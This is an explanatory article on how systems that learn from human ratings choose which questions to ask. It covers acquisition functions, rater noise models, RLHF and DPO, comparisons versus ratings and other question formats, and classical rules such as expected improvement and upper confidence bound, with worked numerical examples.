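# Choosing Which Questions to Ask Human Raters: Acquisition Functions and Query Budgets

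## How a system learns from human ratings, and why questions are rationed

Learning from human ratings is a way to train a machine on a task when nobody can write a formula for success. People, called *raters*, score samples of the machine's behaviour or say which of two samples is better. A statistical model fitted to their answers scores the behaviour they did not see. Human answers take time and money, so people rate only a small share of what the machine does. An *acquisition function* is a formula for choosing that share. It gives each possible question, or *query*, a number for how useful the answer is expected to be, and the system asks a rater the query with the highest number.

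In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues had a five-fingered robot hand practise lifting a small, heavy box over ten rounds of fifteen attempts. Engineers have devised many formulas for the stability of a grasp, but the grasps these formulas favour turn out worse than those a robot learns when a person guides its arm. Judging a grasp is much easier than writing such a formula. In one run, a member of the research team scored six of the 150 attempts on a scale from −1000 to 1000, and the hand learned a firm grasp from those scores.

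### The query loop

Each round of the grasping experiment went through the following steps, and most systems that learn from raters follow some version of them.

1. The *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses its behaviour, produces a batch of *rollouts*. A rollout is one run of the policy, here one attempted grasp.
2. The system reduces each rollout to an *outcome*, a short list of measured features on which the rater's score supposedly depends. For the hand these were the forces at the fingertips.
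3. The acquisition function ranks the available outcomes, and a further rule decides whether the top one is worth a question at all.
4. The rater watches and answers. The hand repeated the chosen grasp for this purpose.
5. A fitting procedure updates the *reward model*, which predicts how good any outcome is. Steps 3 to 5 can recur several times within a round.
6. The reward model scores every rollout in the batch, rated or not, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

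The reward model and the policy have to develop together. An untrained policy produces almost nothing but bad grasps, so a reward model fitted only to those has no good examples to learn from and gives the policy little help in finding a good grasp.

The loop also works with *comparisons*, in which a person says which of two items is better, instead of numerical *ratings*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. The system acted, asked for comparisons and refitted its model in parallel rather than in turn.

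### Predicting the score of something nobody has scored

The reward model has to predict a score for unrated behaviour and also indicate how far to trust the prediction, because most acquisition functions need both. A *Gaussian process* provides them. It treats the unknown values of all possible outcomes as jointly normally distributed, with a correlation that fades as outcomes grow less alike. A rating of one grasp therefore carries information about similar grasps and next to none about very different ones. Daniel and colleagues measured likeness with a common choice of covariance function,

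$$k(o,o')=\theta_0^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert o-o'\rVert^2}{2\theta_1^2}\right),$$

where $\theta_0^2$ is the variance before any ratings come in and $\theta_1$ sets how quickly likeness fades with distance. If the process starts from an average of zero, its prediction for a new outcome $o$ has the mean and variance

$$\mu(o)=\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{R},\qquad \sigma^2(o)=k(o,o)-\mathbf{k}^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

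Here $\mathbf{R}$ lists the ratings so far, and $\mathbf{k}$ lists the covariances between the new outcome and each rated one. The matrix $K$ contains the covariances among the rated outcomes, with $\sigma_n^2$, the variance of the rater's inconsistency, added to each diagonal entry.

For example, suppose the starting variance is 1, the rater's variance is 0.25, and one grasp receives a rating of 0.8. The model's estimate for that grasp becomes 0.64 rather than 0.8, because the rating might have been a fluke, and its variance drops from 1 to 0.2. A somewhat similar grasp, with covariance 0.5, gets an estimate of 0.32 and a variance of 0.8. A grasp unlike the rated one keeps its estimate of 0 and its variance of 1.

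The ratings $\mathbf{R}$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. As long as the constants stay fixed, the system can therefore work out in advance how much any question would shrink its uncertainty, whatever the rater answers. In practice the constants change somewhat, because the system usually estimates them from the same few ratings. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that such estimates can be poor early on. The common remedy is to start from a prior assumption about the constants as well. Computing time is another limit, since for the standard method it grows with the cube of the number of answers, but it hardly matters with six ratings.

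### From hidden value to a choice

A rating can be used directly in these formulas, but a comparison yields only "A" or "B", so the model needs a rule that relates the hidden values of the two options to the chance that the rater picks each. The rule must allow for the rater sometimes picking the worse option.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, is the usual rule for language models. If the options have hidden values $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

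$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=S(r_A-r_B),\qquad S(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With $r_A=2$ and $r_B=1$ the gap is 1, and the rater picks A with probability $S(1)$, about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%.

The probit model reaches a similar curve by a more literal story. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, supposed that the rater perceives each value with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma_n$ and then picks whichever option seems better. This gives

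$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma_n=1$ and the same gap of 1, the rater picks A about 76% of the time. A less careful rater, with $\sigma_n=2$, does so about 64% of the time.

In practice, the choice of model makes little difference. Setting $\sigma_n$ to 1.2 gives probit probabilities of 72% for a gap of 1 and 96% for a gap of 3, within about a percentage point of Bradley–Terry, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reports that the fitted models are usually very similar. The assumptions they share matter more. Both depend only on the difference between two values, so adding 100 to every value changes no prediction, and comparisons can't show whether the options are all good or all bad. Both also imply that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap widens.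 Christiano and colleagues doubted this because people misclick and lose attention even on easy pairs. They assumed that one answer in ten was a coin toss, which means that even a far superior option wins at most 95% of the time.

### Model uncertainty and rating noise

Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds that *kichwa* means "head" and not "tail", and would give the same odds on a coin toss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use these examples in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* to separate two kinds of doubt. Doubt about the word is epistemic uncertainty, which a dictionary can remove, and doubt about the next toss is aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of study can remove. For a system that learns from raters, the corresponding terms are *model uncertainty*, which more answers would remove, and *rating noise*, the variation in a rater's answers to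 the same question.

In the earlier grasp example, the variance of the hidden value is 0.2 after one rating, 0.11 after two and 0.06 after four, while the rater's variance stays at 0.25. About four fifths of the expected variance in a fifth rating is therefore noise, and asking for it is a poor use of the rater's time. Papers differ on whether "predictive variance" includes this noise, and a rule tuned for one convention works poorly under the other. Daniel and colleagues include the noise, while Stenger and colleagues treat the hidden value and the next observation separately.

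With comparisons the two are easier to confuse, because both push the predicted probability towards one half. In Chu and Ghahramani's model the prediction for a new pair is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{2\sigma_n^2+v}}\right),$$

where $v$ is the model's own variance about the difference in value. With an estimated gap of 1 and $\sigma_n=1$, a model sure of its estimate predicts 76%. If $v=2$ the same estimate yields 69%. The percentage alone gives no hint of how much of the doubt an answer could clear up.

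Neural networks do not come with a variance, so a common substitute is an *ensemble*, several reward models trained from different random starts or on different samples of the data. Disagreement among them serves as the measure of model uncertainty. The accounting identity that *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, sets out is

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y]=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]\big]+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid\theta]\big],$$

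with $Y$ the answer (1 for A, 0 for B) and $\theta$ the parameters of one member of the ensemble. The first term on the right is model uncertainty and the last is rating noise. Take ten reward models and two pairs of grasps. The grasps in one pair are nearly identical, and all ten models give A a 50% chance. The other pair is unfamiliar, and five models give A 95% while five give it 5%. The average prediction is 50% and the total variance 0.25 in both cases. For the near-identical grasps all of that is noise. For the unfamiliar ones about 0.20 is model uncertainty and 0.05 noise, and an answer would go a long way towards showing which five models are right.

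*RewardUQ* compared ensembles with Bayesian methods and found that the quality of these uncertainty estimates depended most on the size of the underlying language model and its starting weights. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, and many would probably have done better with one already tuned for judging responses.

Whether a difference in ratings reflects noise or ignorance also depends on which features describe the problem. Two grasps may apply the same force at the fingertips but leave the box at different angles. A rater who cares about the angle will score them differently, and a model given only the forces can only treat the difference as noise. If the angle is added to the features, the model can learn its effect. Disagreement among raters raises the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, culture, expertise,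 fatigue and interface design among the things that shift people's judgements, and adds that labels drift over time. Some tasks have no single correct preference, since one reader may find an answer thorough while another finds it long-winded. A model with a single hidden value per item treats all of this variation as error.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review a partial fix that multiplies the gap between two options' Bradley–Terry scores by a number reflecting each rater's reliability. When the gap is 1, a rater with a multiplier of 3 picks the better option 95% of the time, and a rater with a multiplier of 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time. The multiplier accounts for careless raters but not for raters who want opposite things.

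More of the same data doesn't always reduce model uncertainty, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes cases in which no amount of data from the usual source would remove the uncertainty, but one sample from elsewhere would. The untrained hand is close to such a case, because hundreds more ratings of dropped boxes would reveal very little about a firm grip.

### What a query budget buys

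Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, more than a person can score. Christiano and colleagues needed human answers on less than 1% of their systems' interactions. Each answer took three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The *query budget* is the number of answers that the system may collect. Counting answers is a convention that can mislead, because some answers take longer than others. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had people compare whole runs, but used less than ten times the human time because their clips were so short.

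The value of a rater's answer depends on the goal, and three goals are common. One is to train an accurate reward model, which must be accurate across all the behaviour it may have to judge. The natural test is how well the model predicts answers it was not trained on, and *RewardUQ* measures this by the share of such comparisons in which the model ranks the responses correctly.

Someone who wants the single best option, such as one setting for a controller, doesn't need precise estimates of mediocre ones. The measure in this case is *regret*, the value lost by acting on what the system has learned so far instead of choosing the best option. If the system picks a grasp worth 850 when the best is worth 900, the regret is 50.

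Training a good policy is a different goal. A language model has to respond well to any prompt, so finding a single best option is not enough, and a rater's answer is useful only if it changes what the policy does after training.

Suppose the system asks a rater about two failed grasps, one that never lifted the box and one that lifted it and then dropped it. The answer improves the reward model but does little for a search that has already found firm grasps. Its value to a policy depends on timing. Many learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps, so early on "lifted, then dropped" may be the next step up. Once the hand has stopped dropping things, the same answer no longer helps the policy. Daniel and colleagues therefore wanted a roughly correct reward model at the start and denser ratings around good behaviour once the policy was settling.

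### Language models: RLHF and DPO

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward model fitted to human answers. For a language model the policy is the model itself, and a rollout is its response to a prompt. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses written by people. It then produces pairs of responses to the same prompts, raters choose between them, and the developers fit a reward model $r$ that makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

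$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The second term is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that came out of the imitation stage. Without it the policy can wander into responses unlike any that the raters compared, where the reward model's scores mean little, and collect high scores for bad text.

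*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the policy which maximises the RLHF objective has a known form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two responses to one prompt, so that term cancels, and training reduces to minimising the average of

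$$-\log S\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

over the comparisons, with $y_w$ the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other. If $\beta=0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied reward gap is 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a rater picks A. DPO is much simpler to run. It is not clearly the thriftier user of answers, however: Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that an explicit reward model can have the advantage when data are scarce or the assumptions are somewhat wrong. It also leaves an acquisition function with no separate reward model to consult, so any estimate of uncertainty has to come from the language model.

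### Where the methods came from

Stenger and colleagues trace acquisition functions to 1964, when Harold Kushner proposed trying the point most likely to improve on the best so far. His idea grew into *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a probabilistic model to search for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. In 2007 researchers used it to tune the walking gait of a physical robot. In this line of work, the answer to each query was a measurement. Chu and Ghahramani used a Gaussian process to model human comparisons in 2005 and left the choice of informative comparisons as future work. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) builds on their approach and on 2011 work by Houlsby and colleagues. Daniel and colleagues combined acquisition functions from Bayesian optimisation with a human rater and a policy that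 was still learning, and called their method active reward learning. Christiano and colleagues cited that work for their own way of choosing questions, which replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. Their combination of comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning became RLHF, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it a standard way to train language models in 2022. Liu and colleagues now treat the choice of questions in RLHF as a problem of experimental design, in which the system picks the rater as well as the comparison.

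## Ratings, comparisons and other forms of question

A query budget counts answers, but some answers give a system far more information than others. A comparison has two possible answers, while the grasping experiment's scale from −1000 to 1000 has 2,001. Raters can't make use of most of those numbers, so a rating adds much less information than the size of the scale suggests, and for some tasks it gives no more than a comparison.

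### Bits per answer

Information theory measures an answer by how much doubt it removes. The unit is the *bit*, the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit. It carries that much only if the model gave both options an even chance beforehand and the rater never makes a mistake. If the rater picks the better option 75% of the time, some doubt remains after the answer, and the comparison carries

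$$1-\left(0.75\log_2\frac{1}{0.75}+0.25\log_2\frac{1}{0.25}\right)\approx 1-(0.31+0.50)=0.19\text{ bits}.$$

When the model considers two responses equally likely to be better, a faultless comparison provides 1 bit of information. Matching that takes more than five answers from a rater who is right 75% of the time. A comparison is also less informative when the model already favors one response. If the model gives response A a 90% chance of being better, even a faultless answer provides only 0.47 bits.

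Daniel and colleagues accepted that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, but chose numerical ratings because ranking a new attempt against the best so far yields only a single bit of information. By contrast, they cited a review by the psychologist George Miller, who estimated that people convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge something on a single dimension, enough to distinguish 3 to 15 levels without error.

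This contrast makes comparisons look somewhat worse than they are. Miller's figures come from tasks such as identifying the pitch of a tone or the saltiness of a solution, and the quality of a grasp may be harder to judge. A longer rating scale doesn't help much. In one of the experiments behind the figures, people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. They conveyed about as much information when they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 as when they had to choose among the positions in use.

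A fairer test puts both kinds of answer into the same model. In a Gaussian process, a rating of an item gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1+v/\sigma_n^2)$ bits, where $v$ is the model's variance for the item's hidden value and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the rating noise. In the earlier grasp example, with $v=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.25$, the first rating gives 1.16 bits and a second rating of the same grasp gives 0.42. If the rater instead perceives two unfamiliar and unrelated grasps with the same noise and says which is better, the answer gives about 0.54 bits. The first rating therefore gives about twice as much information as the comparison, and the rater has to watch only one grasp. This result depends on people being equally noisy when they score and when they compare.

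### The case for comparisons

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They designed seven tasks, such as estimating people's ages from photographs or the distances between cities. For each task, they randomly assigned each of 100 workers to give either scores or comparisons. They then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items each worker had scored higher.

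In all seven tasks, the converted scores contained more errors than the direct comparisons. The gap was widest for city distances, where 46% of the converted answers and 17% of the direct ones were wrong. If both answers to a question are equally likely beforehand, a response with a 17% error rate provides 0.34 bits of information, and one with a 46% error rate provides less than 0.01. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% for converted scores and 6% for direct comparisons. The gap was narrowest for advertising taglines, at 31% and 29%. Taglines have no correct ranking, so "error" meant disagreement among workers.

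Direct comparisons were more accurate than comparisons converted from scores. Differences between workers can't explain this, since each converted comparison used two scores from the same worker. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and seeing which score is higher, because direct comparisons could not then be more accurate. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the work, adds that the usual argument for ratings fails because it depends on ratings and comparisons having the same kind of error.

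Such differences do matter when a system pools ratings from several people or collects them over a long time. Suppose one rater gives two grasps 300 and 500, and another gives the same grasps 700 and 800. The raters agree about which is better, but a model with one hidden value per grasp has to fit scores that differ by hundreds of points. A single rater's scale can also drift. A grasp that briefly lifts the box might earn 600 while the hand is dropping nearly everything, but only 200 after an hour of firm grasps. Raters also tend to judge an item against whatever came before it, which is called *anchoring*, so a mediocre grasp gets a high score after three bad ones. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) lists drift and anchoring among the reasons that earlier researchers gave for preferring comparisons. A comparison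 avoids most of these problems because the rater judges both items at the same moment and by the same standard.

Shah and colleagues also asked when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for their coarser answers. If $n$ ratings cover $d$ items evenly, the lowest guaranteed squared error per item is $d\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a rating. The error from comparisons depends on $n$ and $d$ in the same way, but with a different constant. Which form is better therefore depends on the noise in each, and collecting more answers doesn't change it. Because their bounds on the constant are too loose to settle most practical cases, Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial in which people answer a few questions with known answers in both forms.

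### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons can be inconsistent too. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of hidden values fits all three answers. Ou and colleagues note that people sometimes reverse an earlier preference because the context has changed, and that most models treat the reversal as noise.

A single comparison also doesn't show how much better the chosen option is. Many comparisons together can, but only because raters make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of comparisons that A wins against B shows how large the gap between them is. If A always wins, any large gap fits the data equally well. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues' guarantee for comparisons weakens when the items are far apart relative to the noise.

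Strength of preference matters when a change to the policy improves some responses and worsens others. If a change makes nine responses slightly clearer and a tenth one dangerous, a count of comparisons still favours the change by nine to one.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that language models need this missing information about strength of preference. Five people put money values on their preferences between responses in more than 25,000 pairs. Training on these values gave a mean squared error 56% lower than DPO training on the choices alone. The labellers reported informally that stating a value took them 6–10% longer per pair. If that holds up, collecting strength of preference adds little labelling time. However, money values bring back the problem of differing scales, because one person's ten dollars may express the same strength of preference as another's fifty.

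### Sliders

A slider lets the rater compare two options and show how much better one is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot serving a drink. Participants could put the slider at either end for a strong preference, in the middle for none, or anywhere in between. The slider had 21 positions, so an answer could in theory carry up to 4.4 bits of information.

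The researchers assumed that the value $r$ of a robot's path is a weighted sum of features such as speed and height, with weights that the system has to learn. Apart from noise, the slider's position for paths $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\psi=\frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta},$$

cut off at −1 and 1. Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in value between any two paths, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference at which the rater pushes the slider all the way to the end. If a rater simply chooses $P$, the system can rule out weights that make $Q$ better. If the rater sets the slider to 0.4, the system can also rule out weights that make $P$ only barely better or vastly better.

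Wilde and colleagues first tried this on simulated raters in a driving task, comparing it with a three-way choice ("A", "B" or "about equal"). They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones after 20 queries, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They either drew the queries at random or selected them for *information gain*, the expected reduction in model uncertainty.

| Form of question | Random selection | Selection for information gain |
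|---|---|---|
| Three-way choice | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Slider | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Changing the form of the question helped almost as much as choosing the questions well, and the two improvements added up.

Human raters were much less precise than the simulated ones. Their slider noise had an estimated standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the simulation. In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, ten slider answers still predicted a person's later answers better than ten three-way choices did. However, participants found the three-way choice slightly easier, and they didn't rate the robot's final behaviour significantly better after using the slider. This may be because there was little room for improvement, since well-selected three-way choices already led to 97% of the best possible reward in the simulation.

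### Best-of-several choices and rankings

A question can also cover more than two items. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, trained a program to tell positive words from negative ones using three kinds of question:

- **Label:** is this word positive or negative?
- **Selection:** which of these four words is the most positive (or the most negative), and is that word itself positive or negative?
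- **Ranking:** put these four words in order and mark where the positive ones end.

These questions have 2, 8 and 120 possible answers, so they carry at most 1, 3 and 6.9 bits.

The answers enter the model through an extension of Bradley–Terry. When the rater chooses from a set $S$, the probability of choosing item $i$ is

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}}.$$

A ranking can be treated as a series of these choices, in which the rater picks the best item, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If three items have hidden values of 2, 1 and 0, the rater has a 67% chance of picking the best one first and then a 73% chance of ordering the other two correctly. The whole ranking is correct 49% of the time.

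Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested the questions on simulated raters whose answers followed recorded human scores. To classify 75% of words correctly, the program needed 1,310 labels, 468 selections or 191 rankings. Part of the saving from rankings arises because each ranking also labels four words. The 191 rankings contain 764 labels, 546 fewer than the program needed when it asked for labels alone, and the information about order accounts for that difference.

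Ranking a longer list gives more information, but each extra item adds less than the one before. The gain shrinks fastest when raters find the items hard to tell apart, because much of the additional ordering is then noise.

### Written feedback

Someone adjusting the climate in an office might write, "Comfort matters most, but never let it go above 24 degrees." That one sentence settles a large number of comparisons. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, use a language model to work out which ones. Their system repeats four steps:

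1. An acquisition function proposes a batch of settings, and the system measures their outcomes.
2. The language model asks the person questions about their goals or about particular outcomes, and the person replies in ordinary language.
3. The language model reads all the replies so far and judges which of two outcomes the person would prefer. It does this for up to 64 pairs.
4. The system fits a Gaussian process to these comparisons, using Chu and Ghahramani's probit model, and the next round begins.

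The language model could give each outcome a numerical score instead of comparing outcomes. Kobalczyk and colleagues tried this and found that comparisons worked better, much as Shah and colleagues had found with people.

They ran the system on ten test problems, including car design and indoor climate. One written reply per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons, or even 8 to 16 exact measurements of the person's satisfaction. The advantage was largest in the early rounds. General statements about goals are most useful when the system has no information about the person's preferences, and comparisons of specific outcomes become as useful later.

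A second language model, not a person, played the rater in these tests, and its instructions described the true objective. Real raters often can't describe their objective. Deriving many comparisons from one sentence is also risky. If the language model misreads the sentence, dozens of comparisons will be wrong in the same direction, but the Gaussian process treats their errors as independent.

### Six interfaces on the same tasks

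Ou and colleagues compared several of these forms directly. They wrote their paper in 2022 and released it in October 2026. Participants guided a system that adjusted either the settings of a text summariser or the colours of a photograph. The six interfaces were:

- a rating of one item
- a choice between two items, with ties allowed
- separate ratings of several items shown together
- a ranking without ties
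- a ranking with ties
- a ranking in which participants could also show the distance between items

Each interface also had an "I don't know" option. The analysis covered 360 people, 30 for each combination of interface and task. Each person worked on three articles or three photographs. The first four rounds showed a varied set of results, then Bayesian optimisation chose what to show. Participants could stop once they were satisfied, and the system stopped anyone still going after 20 rounds.

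In both tasks, people who rated one item at a time needed significantly more rounds than people who chose between two. Longer lists took more time per round, but for the summaries, the time per item was about the same in rankings as in pairs.

Ou and colleagues recommend rankings with distances, but their results clearly support this only for photographs. The estimated value of the photograph results was 0.17 lower with two-way choices than with rankings with distances, and about 0.06 lower with the other two kinds of ranking. For summaries, the other rankings did about as well as rankings with distances, and two-way choices scored 0.23 higher. These estimates are also hard to compare across interfaces, because they come from models fitted to different kinds of answer and comparisons alone don't fix a zero point for the scale. The satisfaction scores are also inconclusive, because the average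 for summaries made using rankings with ties is 74 out of 100 in one analysis and 59 in another.

Ou and colleagues also warn that people may change their objective during optimisation. Someone who sets out to brighten a photograph may see a warmer version and decide that warmth matters more. Comparisons protect against a drifting scale but not against a changed objective, because the early answers still describe the old one. The usual models assume a fixed objective and give those answers as much weight as recent ones. Ou and colleagues describe this as a known difficulty but did not measure how often it happens.

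### Minutes instead of answers

A budget measured in minutes can favour a different type of question from one measured in answers. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, workers finished the comparison version faster than the rating version in all seven tasks. For city distances, the median times were 84 seconds for comparisons and 305 seconds for ratings. But the comparison version had fewer questions, because each comparison used two items. Response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which analyses the same data, imply that each worker made about half as many comparisons as ratings.

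When the times are divided by the number of answers, comparisons were faster for distances but slower for taglines. Workers took about 10 seconds to compare two distances and 19 seconds to estimate one. They took about 50 seconds to compare two taglines and 34 seconds to rate one. The tagline comparisons were also barely more accurate than the ratings.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people on the word questions, with 83 participants for selections and 63 for rankings. Multiplying their times by the number of answers that the simulated raters needed gives the total cost of reaching 75% accuracy:

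| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Select from four words | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needs less than half as many answers as selection but takes slightly longer overall. The difference is small, and the researchers' own estimates of bits per second are higher for ranking than for selection when the lists are the same length. Selecting from ten words taught the program more per answer than selecting from three, but less per minute. Ten words was the best length they tried for rankings. These results are for single words, and people would need far longer to read and rank ten full-length responses from a language model.

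Kobalczyk and colleagues did not measure how long a written reply takes. If a person needs a minute to write one and five seconds to make a comparison, the reply has to replace more than twelve comparisons to save time. Twelve is the middle of the range of 8 to 16 that they found.

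## Choosing what to have scored: acquisition functions for numerical ratings

When a rater gives numerical scores, each query is about a single item, for which the Gaussian process predicts a score $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The acquisition function combines these into one number. A high $\mu$ is a reason to ask about an item, because it may be the best one, and so is a large $\sigma$, because the item may be much better than predicted. The item with the highest $\mu$ is often not the one with the largest $\sigma$.

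Suppose the best score so far is 7.0 and the system can ask about one of three unrated items. The table shows the values that three classical acquisition functions assign to each item, with the highest value for each function in bold.

| Item | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 | 0.3 | **0.75** | 0.25 | 7.8 |
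| B | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.37 | **0.38** | 9.5 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | **10.0** |

All three functions start from the same predictions, and each picks a different item.

### Probability of improvement

Kushner's rule from 1964 picks the item most likely to beat the best score so far:

$$\mathrm{PI}(o)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(o)-b-\xi}{\sigma(o)}\right).$$

Here $b$ is the best score so far, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\xi$ is an optional margin by which the new item's score must exceed $b$. The table uses $\xi=0$. Item A's prediction is 0.2 above $b$, or two thirds of its standard deviation, so it has a 75% chance of improvement.

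The rule doesn't account for the size of the improvement. If A beats 7.0, it will do so by only 0.33 on average. A system that follows this rule tends to keep requesting ratings for items similar to its current best, and it can use up its whole budget on items similar to a mediocre one.

The margin $\xi$ is meant to prevent this, but somebody has to choose it by hand, and the result depends heavily on the choice. In the example, A wins for any margin below 0.375, B wins between 0.375 and 2, and C wins above 2.

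### Expected improvement

Jonas Močkus proposed a rule in 1974 that also counts the size of the gain:

$$\mathrm{EI}(o)=(\mu(o)-b-\xi)\,\Phi(M)+\sigma(o)\,\phi(M),\qquad M=\frac{\mu(o)-b-\xi}{\sigma(o)},$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. The first term is positive only if the prediction exceeds the best score by more than the margin. The second term grows with the uncertainty. For B the two terms are −0.18 and 0.57, so B wins even though its predicted score is below 7.0.

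Expected improvement is the chance of an improvement multiplied by its average size. A has a 75% chance of gaining about 0.33, B a 37% chance of gaining about 1.03, and C a 16% chance of gaining about 1.58. B therefore has the largest expected improvement.

This rule is right by construction when ratings are exact, only one query is left, and the aim is to finish with the highest-scoring item. With more queries left, it is short-sighted because it doesn't count what a rating of C would reveal about similar items.

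Rating noise causes a more serious problem. The formula treats $b$ as known, but noise may have inflated the best score so far. If the item that scored 7.0 is really worth 6.5, the correct expected improvements are 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, so the system should have asked about A. Stenger and colleagues advise against the standard formula when observations are noisy, but add that its popularity in robotics suggests it may often work well enough. A 2023 variant called logEI uses the logarithm of the expected improvement, which helps when the expected improvements for most items are so close to zero that a computer has trouble telling them apart.

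The noise can also enter through $\sigma$. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) left the noise out of the variance, but the 2015 version included it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, including it raises A's expected improvement from 0.25 to 0.35 but C's only from 0.25 to 0.26. A, the well-understood item, gains most, but this gain is spurious because a lucky score doesn't make a grasp any better.

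### Upper confidence bound

The third rule gives each item an optimistic score:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(o)=\mu(o)+m\,\sigma(o).$$

With a multiplier $m$ of 2, C has an optimistic score of $4.0+2\times3.0=10.0$. Optimism makes sense because a low rating corrects it. If the rater gives C a 4.0, with a noise variance of 0.25, the standard deviation drops from 3.0 to about 0.5, the optimistic score drops to about 5.0, and C is no longer a candidate.

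The weakness is the multiplier. In the example, A wins if $m$ is below 0.58, B wins between 0.58 and 1.67, and C wins above that. Theory offers values that guarantee the search will eventually find the best option, and Daniel and colleagues give one of these:

$$m=\sqrt{2\log\left(\frac{n^{d/2+2}\,\pi^2}{3\delta}\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of ratings, $d$ is the number of outcome features, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With five features and $\delta=0.1$, the multiplier is about 5.3 after ten ratings and 7.0 after a hundred. At 5.3, C's score is 19.8 and A's is 8.8, so the predictions hardly matter and the system mostly asks about whatever it knows least. Stenger and colleagues warn that multipliers from theory can cause too much exploration in practice, and report that people now usually fix the multiplier at a constant.

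### The GP-Hedge portfolio

GP-Hedge, from 2011, avoids committing to one function. Each function in a portfolio nominates an item, and the system follows function $j$ with probability

$$p(j)=\frac{e^{\eta g_j}}{\sum_i e^{\eta g_i}}.$$

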